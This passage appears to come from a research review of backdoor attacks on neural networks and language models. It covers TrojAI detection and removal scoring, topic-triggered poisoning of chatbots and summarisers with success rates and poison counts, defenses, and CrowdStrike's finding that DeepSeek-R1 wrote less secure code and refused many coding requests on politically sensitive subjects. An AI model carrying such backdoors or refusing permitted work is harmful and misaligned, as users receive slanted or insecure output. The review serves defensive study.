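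TrojAI thus gave teams a reason to search for source-specific backdoors, but the time limits made an exhaustive search difficult. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* gives the limit for Round 2 as 24 hours for 144 networks, or ten minutes each. A network with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs, which leaves one second per pair. In Round 11, NIST allowed 15 minutes per network, and some networks had about 130 classes. With roughly 16,770 pairs, that leaves about a twentieth of a second per pair. K-Arm's strategy of quickly dropping unpromising candidates suits these conditions.

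### Whether anyone has compared the mappings

Comparing Round 1 with Round 2 cannot show how much harder source-specific backdoors are to detect, because the organisers also increased the number of classes from five to as many as 25, raised the number of architectures from three to more than 20, and added the filter triggers. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* cites several of these changes together as the reason the later rounds are harder.

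A comparison within Round 2 would avoid this problem. NIST designed the round partly to learn how the number of attacked classes affects detection. For Round 1, NIST plotted detectors' cross-entropy against trigger size, poisoning rate and architecture, and found no clear pattern. The description of Round 2 has no such plots for the number of attacked classes, and the public leaderboard scores each submission on the test set as a whole.

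Most later papers reported pooled results, as the leaderboard did. The K-Arm paper pooled the networks with polygon triggers from all four early rounds. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that TrojAI contains both universal and label-specific backdoors, but evaluates detectors on it by overall accuracy and average time per network. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues calls for standardised benchmarks across tasks such as object detection and segmentation.

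The missing comparison could be made with existing networks. NIST published the Round 2 training networks with a file that records each one's attacked classes, so anyone who runs a detector on them can separate the scores by mapping. With 184 all-to-one networks and 552 clean ones, an AUC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.02. The Round 2 test set would have only about 24 all-to-one networks and 72 clean ones. Its standard error would be about 0.06, so it could reveal only large differences between mappings.

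A 10% false-alarm rate measured on 552 clean networks would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, far more precise than *UMD*'s estimates from ten clean networks. Including many architectures also prevents a team from testing only those on which its method happens to work, which matters for detectors as sensitive to architecture as Neural Cleanse.

### What a good score in TrojAI means

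Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI because detectors often reacted to a network's ordinary mistakes. Clean networks also learn shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. They found that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger networks of the later rounds, while analysing the weights directly worked best on smaller networks when teams had examples for comparison.

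Trigger inversion can therefore work against source-specific backdoors. However, the teams had labelled examples for each round, which most defenders lack, and could adapt their search to the kinds of backdoor in it, including the number of source classes. A defender who downloads a single network does not know whether to search for one target or for pairs of classes.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests a method that doesn't search for a target. It trains a linear classifier on the weights of labelled clean and attacked networks. The paper notes that competing teams usually tailored their methods to each round, while it used one method throughout. The method did well in every active round except Round 13, an object-detection round in which the training and test networks had different distributions and triggers. Such a method may be able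 to detect any mapping represented in its training examples, but TrojAI doesn't show whether it would recognise an all-to-all backdoor. Its failure in Round 13 and MNTD's failure on all-to-all backdoors in *UMD* are reasons for doubt.

### Scoring the removal of a backdoor

TrojAI's second phase also tested backdoor removal. Its main score, fidelity, is the share of attack success that the defense eliminates, multiplied by the share of clean accuracy that it preserves. BackdoorBench uses the defense effectiveness rate, which adds the fall in attack success to 1, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result. Both scores have a maximum of 1, but a defense that changes nothing has a fidelity of 0 and an effectiveness rate of 0.5.

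The two scores treat all-to-all backdoors differently because clean accuracy limits how often an all-to-all attack can succeed. The table applies both formulas to a perfect repair of a Tiny ImageNet network with 58% clean accuracy, and to the heavy blur, described earlier, that researchers applied to the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10.

| Case | Fidelity | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect repair, all-to-one with 100% success | 1.00 | 1.00 |
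| Perfect repair, all-to-all with 58% success | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Heavy blur, all-to-one | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Heavy blur, all-to-all | 0.23 | 0.49 |

Fidelity gives full credit for a perfect repair under both mappings, but it also rewards blur for making an all-to-all network unable to recognise objects. The effectiveness rate scores the blurred all-to-all network about the same as no defense, but it penalises a perfect repair because the attack was weaker before the repair. Averaging either score over both mappings would therefore be misleading. Neither score counts triggered images that end up with a different wrong label. BackdoorBench reports the recovery rate separately as robust accuracy, and TrojAI's leaderboard lists the average accuracy on poisoned inputs.

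TrojAI's removal tests were small, with 24 test networks for image classification and 21 in a 2024 round on language models. In the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce for the language-model round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and an entry named after NIST's sample code had 0.45. They conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

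## Language-model experiments with topic and entity conditions

The label mappings in the image experiments all need a fixed list of classes. A language model that writes summaries, answers or computer code has no such list, but an attacker can still restrict its backdoor to texts about a particular topic or entity, such as a person, company or product. A backdoored summariser might describe one company too favourably and treat all others normally. The topic or entity takes the place of the source class in a source-specific backdoor.

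### When the topic is the trigger

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) defines such a backdoor much like a source-specific one. The attacker chooses a set of inputs, such as all requests that discuss Joe Biden, and a "virtual prompt", such as an instruction to describe him negatively. The model should respond to inputs in the set as if the user had also typed the virtual prompt, and respond normally to all others.

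The inputs about the topic resemble the source classes S, but nobody adds a trigger pattern to the request, because the topic is itself the trigger. The nearest classifier equivalent is an all-to-one backdoor whose trigger is a feature that some inputs already have, like the green car in the survey by Li and colleagues. Ordinary users activate the backdoor by asking about the topic. The model only has to recognise the topic, not a combination of topic and separate trigger.

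Papers use conflicting names for such attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, call a trigger "semantic" if it occurs naturally in the input, such as a politician's name in a news article. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, classifies attacks that respond to a meaning or topic as "triggerless".

Language models also differ from classifiers in their outputs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the classifier literature distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for a specific label, from untargeted ones, which aim for any wrong label, and that this distinction does not cover models that generate text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that a classifier's input has one correct label, so a backdoored classifier has to give a wrong answer to triggered inputs. An article has many acceptable summaries,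 so a backdoored summariser can produce a flattering one that is still accurate. Attack success is then a shift in how often some property appears, which is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean model.

### How much the language work owes to the classifier work

The basic idea of a backdoor came from image classifiers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, credit Gu and colleagues, who wrote *BadNets*, with introducing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also cite *BadNets* and reuse the outlier test from Neural Cleanse. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, cite *BadNets* too and adapt STRIP, a filter for images. Yan and colleagues present their attack as a generalisation of backdoors in classifiers, but they cite a 2019 attack on text classifiers for this and do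 not cite *BadNets*. In a footnote, they say their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning".

The methods for keeping a backdoor narrow seem to have developed separately for images and language models. Tang and colleagues described cover samples for images in 2019, but Yang, Lin and colleagues, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, and Yan and colleagues do not cite them. Yang, Lin and colleagues used correctly labelled counterexamples, which work like cover samples, but the similar earlier idea they mention comes from a 2020 paper on language models. Two groups thus apparently solved the same problem in the same way, which is some evidence that the problem is general.

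### Text classifiers that react to part of a trigger

Yang, Lin and colleagues studied all-to-one backdoors in classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or a post is toxic. The usual triggers were either a rare word or an ordinary sentence. A filter that looks for words whose removal makes a text much more predictable found the rare word in over 98% of triggered reviews and about 70% of triggered posts. It almost never found trigger sentences, though these had a different weakness.

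In one experiment on IMDB film reviews, the trigger for a backdoor in BERT, a widely used language model, was a sentence about going to see a film. The full sentence sent 96.0% of reviews to the target label. Three shorter sentences made from parts of it did so for 94.4%, 92.7% and 39.6%, compared with about 6% in a clean model. Reviewers often write such sentences, so they would set off the backdoor accidentally.

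To measure this, Yang, Lin and colleagues define a "false triggered rate". They insert parts of the trigger into every test text that doesn't already belong to the target class, and average the share that gets the target label. The false-trigger rate used for images is different because it is measured by putting the complete trigger on inputs of the wrong class. Their own attack requires three words to appear together, and its training data includes counterexamples that contain only two of them. The table compares this attack with the sentence trigger.

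| Dataset | Sentence: attack success | Sentence: false triggering | Three words: attack success | Three words: false triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 95.97% | 63.85% | 95.66% | 8.35% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.50% | 55.23% | 99.98% | 4.11% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.54% | 72.02% | 97.18% | 5.50% |
| Twitter posts | 99.98% | 88.00% | 99.97% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw comments | 99.49% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 10.27% |

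On the Jigsaw comments, parts of the trigger sentence worked as well as the whole sentence. With counterexamples, false triggering on IMDB came within about two points of the clean model's error, and attack success hardly changed. The counterexamples may not account for all of the improvement, because the new attack also differed in updating only the embeddings of the three trigger words, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

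The narrower, three-word backdoor was sometimes less durable than the sentence backdoor. When a victim retrained the Yelp model on clean IMDB reviews, its success rate fell to 40.2%, while the sentence backdoor still worked 96.0% of the time. In two other tests, retraining barely weakened the three-word backdoor. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a model retains a fixed sentence more easily than a combination of separate words.

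### Summaries that change when a name appears

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to write with a chosen slant when the input text contains a chosen name, and normally otherwise. They controlled training and used a second model to score the slant. They mostly used BART, a 140-million-parameter model, to summarise BBC articles. Without the name, 40.3% of the summaries were positive, close to the original model's 41.2%. With the name, 65.3% were positive. Overlap with human-written summaries, measured by ROUGE-1, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

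The next table gives the share of positive outputs for this and other tasks. The last row is for GPT-2, a text generator, and the other rows are for summaries.

| Texts | Original model | Backdoored, no name | Backdoored, with name |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
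| Patents | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% |
| Continuations of news text | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% |

In patent summaries, the name raised the positive share by only eight points over the original model, but summaries without the name became 39 points less positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's training penalises the attacker's slant on texts without the name by rewarding the opposite slant. Cover samples serve the same purpose, but they have correct labels that limit how far the model shifts. A patent summary has no correct sentiment, so the correction overshot. An owner who didn't know the name could still notice the change by comparing the model with its clean version.

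Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried 15 triggers, from common words such as "Twitter" to invented people. Eight triggers increased positive summaries by 21.6 to 29.5 points, and the other seven by 8.4 to 11.3. Each group included both common and rare names, but all three invented names were in the stronger group. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.5 to 2.4 points in the stronger group and by about 0.8 to 1 in the weaker one. Training seems to have reached one of two compromises between slant and accuracy, mostly regardless of the name, but it is hard to be sure with one run per trigger.

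The attack was weaker when the attacker could only supply training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a backdoored model to write about 80,000 slanted summaries, added them to the 204,045 clean training examples, and trained a new model on the combined set. The name then raised the share of positive summaries by 12.5 points, about half as much as when they controlled training, even though slanted summaries made up 28% of the combined set.

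### Steering a chatbot on one topic

Yan and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add examples to the data that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, and has no control over training. They attacked Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 instruction-response pairs. Replacing 1% of these pairs (520) with poisoned ones raised the share of negative replies about Joe Biden from 0% to 44.5%, about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, and about abortion from 10% to 32%. The poisoned models' answers to general questions were rated within 0.1 of the clean model's 5.1 on a ten-point scale.

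These rates have a ceiling, as all-to-all success rates do, but here it is because some questions about Biden, such as which president he served under as vice president, leave no room for a negative answer. The stronger model that wrote the poisoned responses gave negative answers only 44% of the time when researchers explicitly told it to, so the backdoored Alpaca had already reached the practical limit. About 50 poison samples were enough to make 40% of its answers about Biden negative.

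The attack was also narrow, although Yan and colleagues added no counterexamples. For each attacked topic, they tested nine related topics with 200 questions each. The table shows results for the most similar of the nine.

| Attacked topic | Rise in negative replies | Most similar topic | Rise in negative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 44.5 points | Kamala Harris | 1.5 points |
| OpenAI | 66.0 points | DeepMind | 5.3 points |
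| Abortion | 22.0 points | Euthanasia | 2.9 points |

DeepMind showed the largest rise of the 27 related topics, but with 200 questions that rise is less than two standard errors from zero. By contrast, Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign network, poisoned with a single source class and no cover samples, classified more than half of all triggered signs as the target class.

The difference probably arises because a network trained on poisoned images can learn to react to the added square alone, while a poisoned reply about Biden contains no separate pattern for the model to learn. The ordinary training data already includes thousands of normal replies on other subjects. These act as counterexamples, as ordinary pictures did in the composite image attack, so the attacker doesn't need to add any.

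Leaks should then occur only where the edge of the topic is unclear, but the tests covered little of that edge because all the related topics were separate subjects. The tests included no question that mentions Biden but is about something else, such as the history of a railway line he used. Such a question would meet a condition on the entity but not one on the topic. In a second attack, Yan and colleagues made the model insert a harmless line into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers and 3.0% of Java answers.

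### Clean examples on the same topic

Clean training data on the attacked topic weakens the backdoor. Yan and colleagues kept the poisoned data at 0.5% of the training set, about 260 examples, and varied the amount of clean data on the same topic.

| Clean on-topic data | Negative replies about Biden | Expected if proportional | Python answers with the inserted line | Expected if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
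| 0% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

The "expected" columns show the first row multiplied by the poison's share of all on-topic data. For Biden, the measured rates follow that share closely. For Python, they fall faster than the share, and the backdoor had nearly disappeared when there was twice as much clean code as poison. The poison's share of the whole training set stayed the same, so it is a poor predictor of how well the attack works.

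*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poison samples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Clean accuracy remained high, as did "near-trigger accuracy", which judging by its name covers inputs that resemble triggered ones. Making the backdoor ignore those inputs therefore did not require more poison samples as the data grew.

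That finding, which agrees with Manoj and Blum's theory, should hold when clean data never contains the trigger, as with an artificial phrase. But when the trigger is a topic, more clean data usually brings more clean examples about it. Alpaca's 52,000 instructions include seven that mention Biden, so a set a hundred times larger, drawn in the same way, would include about 700. On Yan and colleagues' figures, that would be enough to considerably weaken an attack with 260 poison samples. Obscure people and new products should therefore be the easiest targets, since hardly anyone else writes about them. Of the three topics, the model was easiest to steer on OpenAI and hardest on abortion. Yan and colleagues explain this in a similar way, saying that the model had seen far less text about OpenAI before the attack.

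### Backdoors that need several keys

Some attacks require two conditions, as source-specific backdoors do. Huang and colleagues' composite attack, which is unrelated to the image attack of the same name, requires one word in the instruction and another in the text that the instruction refers to. The attacker controls training. The researchers warn that without counterexamples in training, the model may react to either word alone.

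Counterexamples with only one of the words were not enough, because the model still reacted when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, a combination absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues conclude that the position of the words has little effect on the model, and they added three more kinds of counterexample with both words in the wrong places. This makes five kinds, each as numerous as the poison samples, so an attack with 3% poison adds another 15% in counterexamples. That is practical for an attacker who trains the model but not for one who slips examples into a public dataset.

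The next table shows results for three sizes of LLaMA on classifying the emotion in short messages. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the highest false triggered rate among seven ways of getting the keys wrong.

| Poison samples | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.1% / 16.7% | 70.0% / 24.4% | 50.8% / 39.4% |
| 3% | 100% / 2.1% | 89.9% / 3.6% | 96.5% / 2.9% |
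| 5% | 98.3% / 0.7% | 100% / 1.5% | 50.3% / 0.9% |
| 10% | 99.9% / 1.7% | 98.2% / 2.7% | 100% / 1.2% |

Unattacked models had false triggered rates of up to 3%, and the attack's rates were barely higher at 3% poison or more. At 1% poison, the attack often fails and often triggers falsely, as source-specific image backdoors do when poison and cover samples are scarce. On another model, GPT-J, halving the counterexamples at 3% poison raised one false triggered rate to 35%.

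Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poison. Their table supports this only weakly, because the 30-billion model did well at 3%, badly at 5% and perfectly at 10%. Huang and colleagues attribute such dips to models learning the counterexamples too well. Variation between training runs could equally explain them, since the paper reports averages over three evaluations and does not mention training each model more than once. Yan and colleagues found the opposite effect of size for topic steering. Using a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning, they found that negative replies about Biden rose from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. Inserting the line of Python was less effective on a larger model. The effect of size seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

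When the two keys differ in kind, the model tends to rely on the easier one. Huang and colleagues tested a red patch on an image combined with a word in the question. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but in some tests the word alone did so more than 60% of the time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines a special word with a minimum prompt length and reports that the word can dominate the weaker length signal, a problem the researchers had to correct through their choice of training examples. A condition on meaning could be the weaker signal too. If an attacker wanted a password to work only in conversations about medicine, the model might learn the password and ignore the topic.

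Recent work reports more reliable attacks on software agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and e-mail. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested semantic triggers of one to five words on three models. The attack succeeded in over 94% of triggered requests in every setting. Of 5,000 general requests, 0.8% to 1.2% activated a one-word trigger, and at most 0.3% activated a longer one.

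These rates are not comparable with those of Yang, Lin and colleagues or Huang and colleagues. Most general requests are unrelated to the trigger, so they test whether the backdoor stays inactive in everyday use, not whether it distinguishes the right combination of words from one that almost matches. A sentence trigger for film reviews would probably also score well on requests for recipes.

### Can a defender find a condition on meaning?

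Filters that remove suspicious words did little against Huang and colleagues' attack. The predictability filter removed none of the keys in the instruction and 12.1% of those in the text. A second filter, which removes words with unusually high attention scores, left attack success above 95%. A pure topic condition would be even harder for such filters to stop, because the user's request contains no inserted word to remove.

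STRIP also did badly, catching less than 30% of triggered requests at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Huang and colleagues blended the image in each request with 100 clean images and checked how often the answer stayed the same. They suspect that clean requests also kept their answers, because the text of the question largely determines the answer.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that most defenses from image classification cannot work on models that write text, because those defenses assume that each input has one correct label and that a backdoor changes it. Their own defense needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. The defender inserts each name from a list of candidates into many test texts and measures how much the outputs change on average. The defender then flags a name as a possible trigger if it changes the outputs unusually much, using the same median-based test that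 Neural Cleanse applies to labels.

The method identified the trigger in three models, all of which had "Twitter" as the trigger, from a list of 40 company names. "Facebook" also scored high, which the paper attributes to its similarity in meaning. This could help a defender, since a list might expose a backdoor by including something close to the trigger. But the method can find only names on the list, and it has to run the whole test set once for each one.

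The median-based test has the same weakness as in Neural Cleanse. If the attacker's condition were "any large company", most of the 40 candidates would change the outputs, so none would stand out. A defender could avoid this by adding many unrelated names to the candidates, but would have to suspect the problem first.

Trigger inversion faces a more basic difficulty, because a topic condition has no single pattern to recover and a steered answer has no fixed wording to search towards. People can raise the same topic in many ways. A search might still recover a name that reliably raises the topic, but that would be only one example of the condition, and the defender would have to work out how far the condition extends. This argument is based on how the methods work, since none of the experiments described here tested an automatic search on a topic backdoor.

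Inspecting the training data worked better in some cases. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate every training example and discarded those with low ratings. Poisoned examples fell from 1% of the data to 0.03% for negative replies about OpenAI and 0.15% for negative replies about Biden, which brought sentiment on both topics close to a clean model's. The filter worked much less well on negative replies about abortion, where 0.70% remained. For positive replies about Biden, the share rose to 1.14%, because flattering answers are not obviously bad and the ratings missed them. The filter also discarded more than four-fifths of the training data. Instructing the model to avoid bias during use had almost no effect on sentiment.

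### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

These studies implanted their own backdoors, but in November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported something similar in a released model, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers politically sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement. These subjects had no direct connection to the programming task, as Bushell-Embling (2025) notes in *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*.

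TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes the test. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the added wording, ran each combination five times, and scored all 30,250 answers from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The reported likelihood of severe flaws rose by up to 50%, evidently in relative terms. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* gives a rate of about 19% for neutral prompts and 27.2% when the prompt said the task was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a rise of about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

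Like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defense, the method involves guessing candidate subjects, adding them to ordinary tasks and looking for a change. It has the same limit, as it would have missed a condition on any subject outside the 121 variations.

With 250 answers per variation, a rate of 27.2% has a standard error of nearly three points, and the worst result among 121 variations will tend to look worse than it really is. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. CrowdStrike cautioned, in a statement quoted by SecurityBrief UK, that the model does not write insecure code every time these words appear, but that its code is less secure on average when they do.

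An irrelevant phrase changed the quality of the code, which matters to users whatever the cause. The result doesn't show that anyone intended this. CrowdStrike's statement refers to biases in the model's weights and doesn't mention a planted backdoor. The word "injects" in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* suggests a purpose that these figures don't support.

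The flaws could plausibly be accidental. VentureBeat also reports that the model refused 45% of programming requests connected with Falun Gong, even though it had planned a valid answer in its written reasoning. These refusals look like the result of deliberate training on what the model may discuss, and such training could disturb its other behaviour on the same subjects, including the code it writes. The flaws fit this explanation fairly well, since they ranged from hard-coded passwords to code that did not run at all, and a saboteur gains little from code that fails at once. By comparison, Yan and colleagues' implanted backdoor produced one particular line, raising its frequency from 0% to 39.6% of answers.

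None of this rules out a deliberate backdoor, since a careful attacker might prefer a weak, varied effect that is hard to prove. Testing related subjects, as Yan and colleagues did, would show how sharply the effect is limited to particular subjects, but restrictions on political speech and a deliberate backdoor could both affect only the same subjects. Telling them apart would take evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model, such as the training examples that mention these subjects.
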